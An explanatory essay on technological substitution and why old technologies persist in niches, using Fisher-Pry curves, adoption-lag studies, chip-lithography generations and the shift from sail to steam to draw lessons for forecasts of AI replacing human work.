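# Why displaced technologies persist in niches, and what this implies for forecasts of AI substitution

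## What does it mean to say a technology has been displaced?

Technological substitution is the replacement of an old way of doing something with a new one. Synthetic detergent took over from soap in the laundry, and electric light took over from candles. Researchers usually measure a substitution by the new technology's share of use, and they call the plot of that share over time a diffusion curve. Old technologies often survive after losing their main market. They persist in niches, which are limited sets of uses, places or buyers for which the old technology is still the choice. People still buy candles for dinner tables and power cuts, for example.

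Machines can displace human work in the same sense, and forecasters disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will do so. Older technologies offer a long record of what happens after something better goes on sale. The record is easy to misread, because "displaced" can refer to at least five different events:

1. Someone invents the new technology.
2. It becomes better than the old one for some use.
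3. It takes most new purchases.
4. It takes most use.
5. The last user of the old technology gives it up.

Decades can pass between a technology's invention, its capture of most new purchases, its capture of most use, and the disappearance of what it replaces. Inventors were building battery-electric cars in the nineteenth century, but for most of the twentieth the cars suited only a few jobs, such as delivering milk. In Norway they made up 95.9% of new passenger cars in 2025, according to electrive's *Battery-electric cars dominate Norway* (2026). Yet at the end of that year they were only 32% of registered private cars, according to Statistics Norway's *Registered vehicles*. Electric cars there account for most new purchases but not yet most use, and petrol cars are a long way from disappearing.

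Much confusion in forecasting comes from treating evidence of one event as evidence of a later one. If a machine beats a skilled worker on a test, that is evidence that it is better for some use, but not of how many employers will buy it or what they will do with the worker. This is why a capability forecast, which predicts what AI will be able to do, differs from a substitution forecast, which predicts how much human work it will replace.

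### The S-shaped curve

New technologies tend to gain share slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so their share over time follows an S-shaped curve. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of models of this pattern, traces substitution models to work by Mansfield in 1961 and by Fisher and Pry in 1971. Fisher and Pry's model is the usual starting point because it is so simple. In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, they treated an advance as a contest between two ways of meeting the same need, and assumed that the new way gains ground in proportion to how much of the old is left to replace.

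Write f for the new technology's share of use, so that the old one has 1 − f. The assumption is then

(1/f) × df/dt = k(1 − f)

where k is a constant. At the start nearly everything is left to replace, and the new share grows at a proportional rate close to k. Near the end little is left and growth dies away. Solving the equation gives

f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the midpoint, the date at which each technology has half of the use. The left-hand side is the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's, which is 1 at the midpoint and 9 when the new technology has 90%. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the S-curve into a straight line with slope k. A forecaster can fit this line to a few years of data and extend it.

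Fisher and Pry measured the speed of a substitution by its takeover time, the years a new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of use. Over that period the odds (the new technology's share divided by the old one's) rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Because the odds grow exponentially at rate k, the takeover time is ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k.

If the takeover time is 20 years, k is about 0.22 per year, and the odds against the old technology grow ninefold every ten years. The old technology holds 10% of use ten years after the midpoint and 1.2% twenty years after it. The table compares this with a takeover time of 58 years, the longest among Fisher and Pry's cases. The shortest was about eight years.

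| Years after the midpoint | Old share if takeover takes 20 years | Old share if takeover takes 58 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 30 | 0.14% | 9% |
| 40 | 0.02% | 5% |

Long survival doesn't by itself show that a technology has a niche. An old technology that still has 9% of use thirty years after the midpoint of its replacement may just be disappearing slowly.

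A niche shows up as a departure from the curve. Under the formula, the old technology's share keeps shrinking towards zero. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978) states the underlying assumption in its executive summary, which is that once a new technology has gained a few percent of the market, it will go on to take all of it. If some users never switch, the old share levels off instead. Suppose 5% of use stays with the old technology for good. In the 20-year case, the old technology would still have at least 5% thirty years after the midpoint, where the formula gives 0.14%, and the straight line on the logarithmic plot would bend and run flat. To find a niche, one fits the curve to the main part of the substitution and looks for an old share that is both above the fitted line and no longer falling.

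The line can fit the early years of a substitution well and still give a wrong forecast. Peterka and Fleck (1978), in the theoretical volume of the same study, reprint Fisher and Pry's list of seventeen substitutions, among them margarine for butter and synthetic for natural rubber. Most fall close to a single line once each is scaled by its own takeover time. The main outliers come from rubber, where a wartime push for the synthetic product disturbed the trend. But the list also includes plastic replacing metal in cars, with a midpoint in 1981, ten years after Fisher and Pry's paper came out. That midpoint was a forecast, and cars are still mostly metal.

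The method's most impressive results and its clearest failure both came from forecasting energy use. Cesare Marchetti, who extended the model to several competing fuels, used data from before 1940 to predict oil's share of American energy use up to 1970, and Peterka and Fleck put the error at under one percentage point. Marchetti and colleagues later examined about 300 cases and found consistently good fits. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) compares the classic world chart with data up to 2020 and finds that coal and natural gas had begun to leave their predicted paths as early as the mid-1960s. Supporters of the model had long expected the gaps to close, but they widened. Modis adds that Fisher and Pry themselves had warned of "locked" market segments that might prevent a substitution from finishing.

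Modis recovers the straight lines by starting in 1965 and counting coal and oil as one competitor. This is a weak defense of the formula, since he picks the groups partly because they give straight lines. The formula is more useful as a baseline for how a substitution would proceed if nothing delayed it, because departures from that path show where something did.

A further limit, more important for forecasting, is that nobody can estimate k before people start to buy the technology. The 1978 study acknowledges this about Fleck's version of the theory, in which the critical parameters "have to be measured post hoc". Rapid technical progress does not guarantee a large k either. In a passage that *Killer Technologies* (2019) quotes, Fisher and Pry wrote that the speed of a substitution is "not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance". They thought it reflected how unevenly matched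 the two competing technologies are. A technology can improve very fast and still spread slowly if the old one remains good enough or is hard to switch away from.

### What to count

The Fisher–Pry curve describes the old technology's share of total use. If the total grows faster than that share shrinks, people use more of the old technology even as its share falls. This happened with coal in 2025. World energy demand rose by 1.3% and coal demand by 0.4%, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, so coal's share fell. But the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* puts coal demand at a record 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025 and forecasts 8.94 billion for 2026. Similarly, human translators could do a falling share of all translation and still have more work, if cheap machine translation led people to have far more text translated.

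Displacement can be measured in the stock, which is what is in use now, or in the flow, which is what people buy each year. Once people buy only the new technology, the stock changes only as fast as old units leave it. Norwegian private cars scrapped in 2025 were on average 19 years old. Statistics Norway's figures imply that the number of cars with an engine, including hybrids, fell by about 100,000 that year, from a stock of some 2 million. At that pace they would take another twenty years to disappear, even with hardly anyone buying new ones. Sources also differ on the stock itself. electrive reports that electric cars overtook diesel cars on Norway's roads during 2025, while Statistics Norway still counted about 5,000 more diesel cars than electric ones at the end of December, perhaps because it includes ambulances and motor homes among private cars.

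With jobs, the stock is the number of people employed and the flow is the number hired. If an employer stops hiring but dismisses nobody, the flow drops to zero immediately, while total employment falls only gradually as people retire or resign.

A person or firm can take up a new technology and keep the old one. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (Scialla, Patriarca et al., 2026) simulates a population in which some people have only the old option, some only the new, and some both. In the model, a person with both options who meets someone with only one uses that one. Many people can therefore have the new option while the old one still accounts for much of the use. Likewise, if AI adoption means the number of firms or people that use AI at all, it can rise without AI replacing any worker.

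The simulations also show that the shape of a curve can't settle why an old technology is still around. A long plateau for the old technology may mean that few people are trying the new one, or that many try it and drop it. Scialla and colleagues produced fast replacement, long coexistence, delayed collapse and lasting resistance by changing only how users learn, keep and choose between the two options. Their model had no prices or infrastructure, though these may still matter in real markets.

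*Task and occupation.* A task is one piece of work, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks that one kind of worker does. Suppose bookkeepers spend half their hours entering invoices and the other half chasing late payments and explaining the accounts to the owner. If software takes over all the invoice entry, it has completely replaced them in that task but has replaced only half of the occupation's hours. Employers might then keep half of the bookkeepers, keep them all and have them chase more payments, or hire more because cheaper bookkeeping brings in enough new customers. Measures of exposure estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, not how much it has been adopted or how it has affected employment. Bookkeepers can therefore have a high exposure score even if nobody has bought the software.

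The petrol car is nearly gone from Norway if we count new purchases, but plainly not if we count all the cars on the register. Buyers registered 487 new petrol cars in 2025, out of 179,549 new passenger cars, or about one in 370, as the news site Electrek reports. The remaining market for new petrol and diesel cars was mostly specialised vehicles, such as wheelchair-accessible cars and police vehicles, according to Daily Sabah's *Electric vehicles take record 96% share of Norway car market in 2025*. This looks like the beginning of a niche. At the end of the year, 677,625 petrol cars were still on the register, 23% of the total.

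The answer changes again if the question is about engines in general. In November 2026, 97.7% of new Norwegian passenger cars were electric, according to the German news report *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026). The figure for new lorries that month was 29.7%, as Øvrebø (2026) shows in *Hver fjerde nye lastebil elektrisk i år*, and only 5.8% of all lorries in the country were electric. Vans fall in between. In August, 44.9% of new vans were electric, compared with 98.7% of new cars (Ackx, 2026, *Norway's new cars are 98.7% electric. Its new vans are 44.9%*).

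One claim about AI is that substitution will be fast, with AI's share of the work going from 10% to 90% within a few years. Many older substitutions took decades. That share has to be measured in hours or output, not in the number of firms that have bought a licence. Another claim is that substitution will be uniform, with similar takeover times across tasks and occupations and no large group of uses or buyers that keeps choosing people. Either claim could be true without the other. Norwegian buyers have almost stopped buying new cars with combustion engines, but most of the new lorries they buy still have them. AI could likewise take over some kinds of work within a few years and leave others nearly untouched.

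## How long do superseded technologies usually stay in use?

Most replacements that researchers have timed took a few decades, but some took less than five years and others more than a century. Some studies measure the time between an invention and its adoption in a country, and others measure how long the new technology then takes to replace the old one. Neither interval is the old technology's full lifetime, though together they cover much of it.

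### The wait before adoption

The broadest data measure how long new technologies take to reach different countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate the lag between the invention of each of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, and its adoption in each of up to 166 countries. The mean lag was 47 years and the median 35, with a standard deviation of 39. In the journal version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the mean at 45.

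Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from how the growth in its use slowed over time. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's use depends on national income, a steady trend and a multiple of ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. The slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T), so it falls from 0.1 ten years after adoption to 0.02 after fifty. A country where use is still rising steeply must therefore have adopted the technology later than one where growth has slowed. For steam and motor merchant ships, this gives adoption dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

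In nearly a third of the 1,278 cases with enough data, the method implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before anyone invented it, and Comin and Hobijn dropped those estimates. The lag also marks when the new technology arrived, which can be long before the old one went out of use. For example, American shipowners kept building sailing ships for decades after 1813.

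*How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies and 139 countries. It found a mean lag of 41 years, a median of 36 and a standard deviation of 35. A tenth of the lags were seven years or less, and a tenth were 81 years or more. Taken alone, differences between technologies account for 58% of this variation, and differences between countries account for 28%.

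Countries can also adopt a technology but continue to use it relatively little. On average, developing economies used the technologies they had adopted at only 53% of the intensity of advanced economies, according to Fink and colleagues. Some of that gap probably comes from continued use of older technologies, and some from people doing less of the activity by any method.

### How long the takeover takes

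The best-known collection of takeover times is Arnulf Grübler's *Time for a Change* (1996), which covers 265 changes in the United States, including social changes such as the spread of literacy. The mean takeover time was 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42, but the most common durations were between 15 and 30 years. A minority of very slow changes, some lasting two or three centuries, puts the mean well above the typical case.

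The mean also depends on who picked the cases. Grübler and his colleagues had studied 117 of the 265 themselves, and those averaged 57.5 years. The 148 they added from other people's work must therefore have averaged about 28, so the "about 40 years" quoted as the normal takeover time is an average over two quite different samples. Perhaps the group's interest in energy and transport led it to slow cases.

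Much of the variation in these durations comes from how many things have to change together. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) compares transport in the United States and the Soviet Union. Replacing steam locomotives, which left the track in place, had a takeover time of 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union. Track upgrades took 26 and 27 years. The American railway network took 54 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its full length, while the Soviet one grew in two waves of 37 and 44 years. For all transport infrastructure together, the figure was 80 years in both countries. The two economies were very different, so these durations probably depend more on the technology than on how a country makes its investment decisions.

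Using Charlie Wilson's data on 13 energy technologies, Grubler and colleagues report that each technology's capacity took longest to grow in the region that first developed it and less time in the regions that followed. Later regions can buy a version that the first region has already paid to improve. A fast takeover in a country that adopted late is therefore weak evidence of how fast a technology that nobody has yet adopted widely will spread.

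Takeover times also leave out the slow start. For 16 energy technologies, it took an average of 22 years from first regular sales for 2.5% of potential users to adopt. If the takeover time is 30 years, the substitution curve implies that the new technology needs about 10 years to get from 2.5% to 10%, then 30 more to reach 90%. The old technology would still account for a tenth of use some 62 years after its rival went on sale. With a takeover time of 15 years, the total is about 42 years. Energy technologies may be unusually slow to spread at first. A new technology is also often worse than the old one when it first goes on sale, so these totals partly reflect how long it took to become better.

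### Have lags become shorter?

Adoption lags have fallen for two centuries. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years sooner, on average, for every decade later that someone invented it. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Fink and colleagues estimate that lags shrink by about 1.1% for each year later in the date of invention, which amounts to two thirds over a century. Their averages for individual technologies show the trend and also some large exceptions:

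| Technology | Invention date used | Mean adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The date of invention is sometimes a matter of choice. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype. If they had counted from nineteenth-century electric cars, its lag would be over a hundred years.

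Part of the decline also comes from when the data end. The 4G data end in 2023, fourteen years after the first network opened, so no country's lag could be longer than that, and countries that had not yet adopted 4G are left out of the average. Railways had far longer to spread, so their measured lags could be much longer. The cutoff can't explain the whole trend, because personal computers also had decades to spread and their average lag was still 14 years. But it is a reason for caution about the very short lags at the bottom of the table.

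The evidence for a sharper acceleration since 1990 is even weaker. It rests on three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), and the data for these measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. An operator can put 4G equipment on masts it already owns, so introducing these networks is more like replacing the locomotives than building the railway.

Findings on takeover times conflict. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* examined 31 consumer durables and found that the time they took to go from 10% to 90% of eventual household ownership halved, from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980. Expense made a sizable difference to the speed, and the acceleration was related to economic and demographic change. Grübler doubted that any individual technology spread faster than it would have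 in the past, other things being equal. He thought life seemed to change faster because many more technologies were spreading at once.

Both could be right about their own cases, because a household can buy a television without waiting for its neighbours, whereas a railway or an electricity system needs many people to invest together. The long lags for solar power and electric cars suggest that a technology doesn't spread quickly just because it was invented recently.

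### Ten generations of chip-making machines

The averages don't explain why one technology takes over in a year and a similar one takes ten. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, two management researchers, studied this question within a single industry to avoid comparing very different markets. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* covers ten generations of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, from 1972 to 2009. Chipmakers need finer patterns to fit more onto each chip. Each new generation performed better than its predecessor at launch. Some became dominant after about a year, others took up to ten years, and three never became dominant.

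Since all ten were better, performance at launch couldn't explain much of the difference. Adner and Kapoor proposed two other variables. The first, the ecosystem emergence challenge, is how far the new technology still lacks the components and complements it needs. The second, the ecosystem extension opportunity, is how much the old technology can still gain from improvements in its own components and complements.

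A lithography machine needs a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and a resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. If no available resist can record a new machine's finer image, the chipmaker has paid for precision it can't use. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton about a new technology that performed three or four times better than the old one but lacked a critical element, and compared it to an excellent camera with poor film. Kapoor's example of the other variable, improvement in the old technology, is the petrol car. Better engines and fuels made it much more economical while electric cars still lacked charging stations.

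To measure the two variables, Adner and Kapoor spent almost two years on fieldwork and interviewed more than 30 people from different parts of the industry. They also collected data on the elements each technology depended on, and compared each new technology with the one it was meant to replace. They could then check whether the state of the two ecosystems at each transition was consistent with how long the new technology took to become dominant.

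The two variables give four patterns. The table uses the everyday examples from Adner and Kapoor's work that Scialla and colleagues list.

| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology has much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| **New technology has what it needs** | *Creative destruction*: fast replacement, as when inkjet printers replaced dot-matrix printers | *Robust coexistence*: both keep a real share for a long time, as with hybrid and conventional car engines |
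| **New technology lacks something important** | *Illusion of resilience*: little change for years, then fast replacement, as when satellite navigation replaced paper maps | *Robust resilience*: the slowest replacement, or none, as with barcodes and radio-frequency tags |

The illusion of resilience matters most for anyone who reads a high market share as a sign of safety. An old technology may keep its share only because the new one lacks a part it needs. Suppose a new machine can print three times as finely as the old one, but the only resist on the market blurs the image so much that the two give similar results. Chipmakers keep buying the old machine, and its share hardly changes, even though nobody has improved it. When a better resist goes on sale, buyers of the new machine get the whole threefold gain at once, and the old machine has no improvements to offset it.

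Robust resilience can look exactly the same until that point. Market share alone can't distinguish the two, so a forecaster has to find out whether the old technology is still improving and whether anyone is close to supplying what the new one lacks.

Adner and Kapoor's ten transitions, spread over four patterns, are a small sample from an industry with a few expert buyers. The people interviewed also knew how each contest had ended, which may have affected how hard they remembered the obstacles being. The simulations by Scialla and colleagues showed that a curve with the right shape doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. Adner and Kapoor have stronger evidence than a matching curve because they looked at the complements directly. Still, their two variables seem more useful for deciding what to watch than for predicting when a substitution will happen.

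According to Kapoor, the semiconductor industry predicted in its published roadmaps that new lithography technologies would reach the mainstream in three to five years. More often than not they took twice as long, and many never got there. The forecasters were wrong about the timing even though they had money at stake, knew the technology well, and correctly believed, with good reason, that it was better.

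### Do old technologies ever die?

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly defends the popular idea that technologies almost never become extinct. He took a page of farm tools from an 1890s American mail-order catalogue and found that people were still making new versions of every tool on it.

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that historians should study the technologies people use, and that they would then find old ones still important long after historians have turned to newer inventions. The German army of the Second World War, for example, relied heavily on horses. Edgerton also accepts that technologies disappear and that some later return, so his claim is more careful than the one people often cite him for.

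Kelly's claim is very hard to refute because a single maker anywhere in the world is enough for a technology to count as surviving. Even if a replacement followed the substitution curve perfectly and the old technology had no niche, a few users would remain for a long time. With a takeover time of 12 years, the old technology would still have about 1/59,000 of total use thirty years after the midpoint. In a market of ten million users, that is about 170 people, which might be enough to keep one small workshop busy. Kelly could count this as survival, but the technology would no longer support most of the people who had made a living from it.

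For forecasting, the useful test is whether people still choose the old technology because it does a job well enough for its price. Someone who chips flint arrowheads at the weekend has kept a skill alive, but that tells us nothing about whether stone can compete with steel. By this test, many technologies have died or come close, and some went quickly:

- *Open-pollinated corn.* The study of diffusion curves began with Zvi Griliches's 1957 work on hybrid corn, as Fink and colleagues note. In Iowa, hybrid seed went from about 10% to 90% of the corn acreage in roughly four years in the late 1930s, and almost all of the rest soon followed.
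- *Horses on American roads.* Cars replaced riding and carriage horses with a takeover time of 12 years, by Grübler's figures. Millions of horses and mules used for transport practically vanished from the roads in under three decades.
- *Cars without catalytic converters.* When American rules brought in these exhaust-cleaning devices, practically all new cars had them in less than a year. Grubler and colleagues report that they were in 80% of the American fleet after 10 years and 98% after 20.

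In each case the buyer could replace one item and keep most of what surrounded it. Farmers could plant hybrid corn in the same fields. Most had previously saved seed from their own crop, but they had to buy hybrid seed every year because hybrid corn loses its vigour when its seed is replanted. Grübler suggests that horses and cars without catalytic converters disappeared at the same speed because a working horse and a car both lasted about ten to twelve years. Converters were also required by law, so their spread is poor evidence of what buyers would have chosen on their own.

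Other apparently fast cases look slower when measured by use instead of sales. In Brazil, flex-fuel cars, which can run on petrol or ethanol, reached about 90% of new car sales by 2009. But in 2010 they were only 40% of registered cars, and Grubler and colleagues put ethanol's share of road transport energy at 18%.

Kelly's catalogue also shows why examples of survival are so persuasive. It lists goods that had already succeeded well enough for a national retailer to stock them, and nobody keeps a similar list of failures. In the nineteenth century, American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on spark catchers for wood-burning locomotives, whose sparks set fire to forests and houses. Grübler writes that none of these devices solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. People who look for old technologies today will see candles and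 bicycles, and are unlikely to think of spark catchers.

This is survivorship bias, and it makes persistence look more common than it is. The collections of takeover times are biased the other way, because researchers mostly study innovations that succeeded. The sociologist Everett Rogers pointed this out, and Grubler and colleagues repeat it. In their example, Indonesian households switched quickly to bottled gas for cooking after the government gave away stoves and subsidised the fuel, while many programmes in India had produced no comparable change by the time Grubler and colleagues wrote. A study of fast transitions would naturally include Indonesia and leave out India.

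A technology that never reaches 90% of use has no takeover time, so averages leave it out. An average for the lithography machines Adner and Kapoor studied would include the seven that became dominant and omit the three that never did, although the old machines lasted longest against those three. The usual figure of 15 to 30 years is therefore an estimate of how long a replacement takes if it succeeds. A forecaster also has to estimate the chance that it will succeed, which requires a sample that includes failures.

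## Why does a better technology not take over every use at once?

A new technology is usually better for some uses decades before it is better for others, but a takeover time treats all the uses of the old technology as one market. Steamers carried mail across the Atlantic from about 1840, yet owners were still ordering new sailing ships for the longest routes in the 1890s, which money already spent on old ships can't explain.

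Steam's main advantage was speed. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) uses nearly 70,000 arrivals at Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 to compare steam and sail voyages from the same ports, and estimates that steam cut travel time by about 70%. Owners probably put steamers on the routes where speed was most profitable, which would inflate that figure, and a second method that allowed for this gave 61%. Even at 61%, a steamer could make five passages in the time a sailing ship needed for two, so its owner could spread the cost of the ship and crew over much more cargo. But the owner also had to buy coal, which a sailing ship did not need.

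### Coal and distance

A steamship owner had to buy coal and give up cargo space to carry it. The Britannia, the Cunard line's first Atlantic steamer, needed 570 tons of coal to reach New York and carried only 224 tons of cargo, according to GG Archives' *Coal Used in Steamships*. Later ships did better, but The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* estimates that a steamship built in 1855 still needed about 40% of its cargo space for the coal to cross the Atlantic.

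Suppose a steamer can hold K tons, burns q tons of coal per mile and makes a voyage of d miles without refuelling. It has room for K − qd tons of paying cargo. If each mile costs m for the ship and crew, and coal costs p per ton, then moving one ton of cargo one mile costs

(m + pq)/(K − qd)

A steamer needs more coal for a longer voyage, which leaves less room for cargo and raises the cost per ton-mile. Suppose a steamer holds 1,000 tons and burns a tenth of a ton of coal per mile. Each mile costs 700 for the ship and crew and 100 for coal, in units where a sailing ship's cost per ton-mile is 1. On a very short trip, almost the whole hold is free for cargo, and the steamer's cost per ton-mile is about 0.8. On a voyage of 2,000 miles, it carries 200 tons of coal and 800 tons of cargo, and its cost per ton-mile is 1. Beyond that break-even distance, the sailing ship is cheaper.

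If a better engine halves the coal burned per mile, the break-even distance rises from 2,000 miles to 5,000. If coal use halves again, it rises to 11,000. The distance grows faster than the engine's efficiency because each improvement both reduces the coal bill and frees space for cargo.

The economic historian Knick Harley estimated the real costs in a chapter of *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History* (Fischer and Panting, 1985). In the mid-1850s, carrying a million ton-miles of cargo by steamer cost about £138 on a 500-mile voyage, £150 on a 3,000-mile voyage and £183 on a 10,000-mile voyage. By the early 1870s, the cost was £100 for 1,000 miles, £111 for 5,000 and £115 for 10,000. Sailing ships, by contrast, cost less per mile on long voyages than on short ones. Stopping to refuel helped steamers little because British coal was competitive in most of the world until late in the century,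 so a steamer either carried its own coal from Britain or paid for coal that someone else had shipped from there.

Engines improved steadily. In the late 1850s they burned about five pounds of coal per horsepower each hour, and by the mid-1860s about 3.5. Compound engines, which used the same steam in two stages, brought this down to 2.1 pounds, and three-stage engines reached 1.5 by 1890. Harley combined cost estimates with records of the ships on each route to date when steam became competitive for bulk cargo:

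| Approximate date | Trade | Distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | up to 3,000 |
| 1870 | North Atlantic grain | 3,000 |
| 1870 | Bombay | 6,200 by the Suez Canal, 11,500 round Africa |
| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 |
| 1880 | Calcutta | 8,200 by the canal, 11,500 round Africa |
| 1895 | Grain and ore from the American west coast | 13,500 |

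Other estimates also show the break-even distance rising over time, but their figures differ. *The Collier Problem* (Woods, 2024) puts it at 2,500 nautical miles in 1850 and 8,600 in 1890. Its 1850 figure is far above Harley's 500 miles for 1855. For bulk cargo, Harley's dates are probably the better guide, since he checked them against the ships that served each route.

Users on the same route also differed in how much they would pay for speed. Across the Atlantic, subsidised steamers took over mail and wealthier passengers first. Emigrants to New York switched from sail to steam during the 1850s and 1860s, and grain followed from about 1870. The gap between mail and bulk cargo was similar on the route to India. Around 1830, sailing ships took an average of 108 days to carry mail from London to Bombay. By 1840, steamers and an overland stage through Egypt had cut this to 39 days, but steam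 could not compete for bulk cargo at Bombay until about thirty years later.

Steam's advantage over sail also depended on winds and wages. The economist Luigi Pascali points out that, because of Atlantic wind patterns, a clipper (a fast sailing ship) took about as long for a round trip from Lisbon to Cape Verde as for one to Salvador in Brazil. A steamer needed only half as long for the Cape Verde trip, so Pascali concludes that steam shortened some routes far more than others. *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen, 2004) reports that the gains from steam also varied between countries, mainly with wages and the cost of capital.

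The last big sailing ships worked on long routes with cheap, heavy cargoes. They dominated the voyage from Europe to the American west coast and back until the First World War, about twenty years after steam became competitive there. Woods judges that costs turned decisively against sail on the vast majority of routes between 1910 and 1915, just as the Panama Canal opened. A few large sailing ships carried Australian grain to Europe until 1939, and the Pamir made the last commercial voyage under sail round Cape Horn in 1949.

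Steamers made up nearly half of arrivals at Barcelona by the 1870s and more than 80% by 1910. The remaining sailing ships were small, averaging 175 tons in 1915, compared with 1,020 for steamers. If a fifth of arrivals were still under sail, they would have made up only about 4% of the tonnage. Perhaps they survived because many coastal cargoes were too small to fill a steamer.

### The threshold model

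Economists describe this pattern with a threshold model. Each user would gain b by using the new technology instead of the old one, at an extra cost c, and switches when b is greater than c. As the new technology improves or becomes cheaper, more users cross that threshold. The old technology's niche consists of the users who have not crossed it, because their gain is small or their cost of changing is high.

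A threshold model can produce an S-shaped curve without Fisher and Pry's assumption about what is left to replace. If a few users have a lot to gain, most have a moderate amount and a few have almost nothing, a steady fall in cost will bring in a few users, then many, then a few again. The two models can fit the same early data and still give different forecasts. With Fisher and Pry's formula, forecasters can calculate the pace of the remaining substitution from the early years, but in a threshold model the early adopters are the users with the most to gain, so how fast they switch is poor evidence of how fast those with the least to gain will switch.

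The number of users who switch in a given year depends on how fast the threshold is moving and how many users are close to it. Users of one kind are often at about the same distance from it. Every cargo of grain from New York to Liverpool travelled about 3,000 miles and was about equally urgent. While the break-even distance rose from 1,000 miles to 2,500, sail remained cheaper for all of them. When it passed 3,000, steam became cheaper for the whole trade, although engines were improving no faster than before. Steady progress can therefore leave an old technology dominant in one class of uses for decades and then displace it within a few years.

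Harley's figures suggest that steamers' cost per ton-mile came to vary less with distance on long routes. In the mid-1850s, it was 22% higher on a 10,000-mile voyage than on a 3,000-mile one. By the early 1870s, it was less than 4% higher on a 10,000-mile voyage than on a 5,000-mile one. A small further fall in the cost of steam could then open a very wide range of routes to steamers at once. The actual change was more gradual than this implies, because sailing ships' costs per mile fell with distance.

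A change outside the technology can also push users past the threshold for switching. The Suez Canal opened in November 1869 and was unsuitable for sailing ships, which still had to go round Africa to reach Bombay. Steamers had been competitive with sail only up to about 3,000 miles, but they could now compete on the 6,200-mile voyage to Bombay through the canal because sailing ships had to travel nearly twice as far. A five-year boom in steamship building followed. The longer voyages made fuel savings more valuable, so nearly all owners chose the compound engine even though it was still expensive.

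Sailing ships still made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and neighbouring Sind throughout the 1870s. Even when a new technology suddenly becomes cheaper than the old one, use can shift slowly, partly because someone has to build the new equipment. Cohn (2005), in *The Transition from Sail to Steam in Immigration to the United States*, used passenger lists to time the switch among emigrants to New York. The accepted economic model allowed for a switch within a few years, but it took about 15. Cohn attributes the delay to shipowners building steamships slowly because they were unsure how many emigrants there would be and how steamship technology would develop.

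### Sailing ships that carried coal for steamers

Steamships took cargo away from sailing ships but also created a new cargo for them, coal. Steamers on long routes had to refuel at coaling stations, many of them far from any good mine, so ships had to bring the coal in. Steamers were badly suited to this because they burned so much coal themselves. One that needed 40% of its hold for fuel each way could deliver only a fifth of a hold. Sailing ships burned none, and their unpredictable arrival times mattered little because the coal went into stockpiles.

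Woods uses the term "collier problem", after the ships that carry coal, for a new technology's dependence on the one it is supposed to replace. He quotes an estimate that the P&O line's 50 steamers needed 170 sailing colliers to supply them. To measure the trade more widely, he used records from the Lloyd's insurance market of ships lost between 1900 and 1904. About a quarter of the 1,813 lost sailing ships with a recorded cargo were carrying coal. For 1900 alone, coal accounted for 31% of the tonnage, more than any other cargo. Many of the ships were bound for ports with coaling stations.

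Lost ships are an imperfect sample. Coal can shift or catch fire at sea, so ships carrying it may have been more likely to appear on the lists. Some of the coal was for factories, railways and homes. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Coal at Sea* reports that world coal exports grew from around 3 million tons in the mid-nineteenth century to more than 95 million by the First World War, and steamships were only one reason. Little other research is available to check Woods's estimates, since *Coal as a Freight, Coal as a Fuel*, a thesis on the British coal trade, found no scholarly work on the coaling stations themselves.

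Woods also overstates the case by writing that steamships could not have functioned without sail. Steamers could have carried the coal at a higher price, which would have made steam more expensive on long routes and slowed its spread. The evidence supports the weaker claim that more steamships meant more work for sailing ships, in the same decades that steamers were taking other cargoes from them.

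This kind of demand can grow as long as the old technology is the cheapest source of something the new one needs. But the niche is insecure, because the new technology may become good enough to supply that need itself. More efficient steamers gradually took over the coal trade, and ships then changed to oil. Sailing colliers had largely disappeared within a few years of the First World War, though big American schooners still carried coal along the coast in the 1920s.

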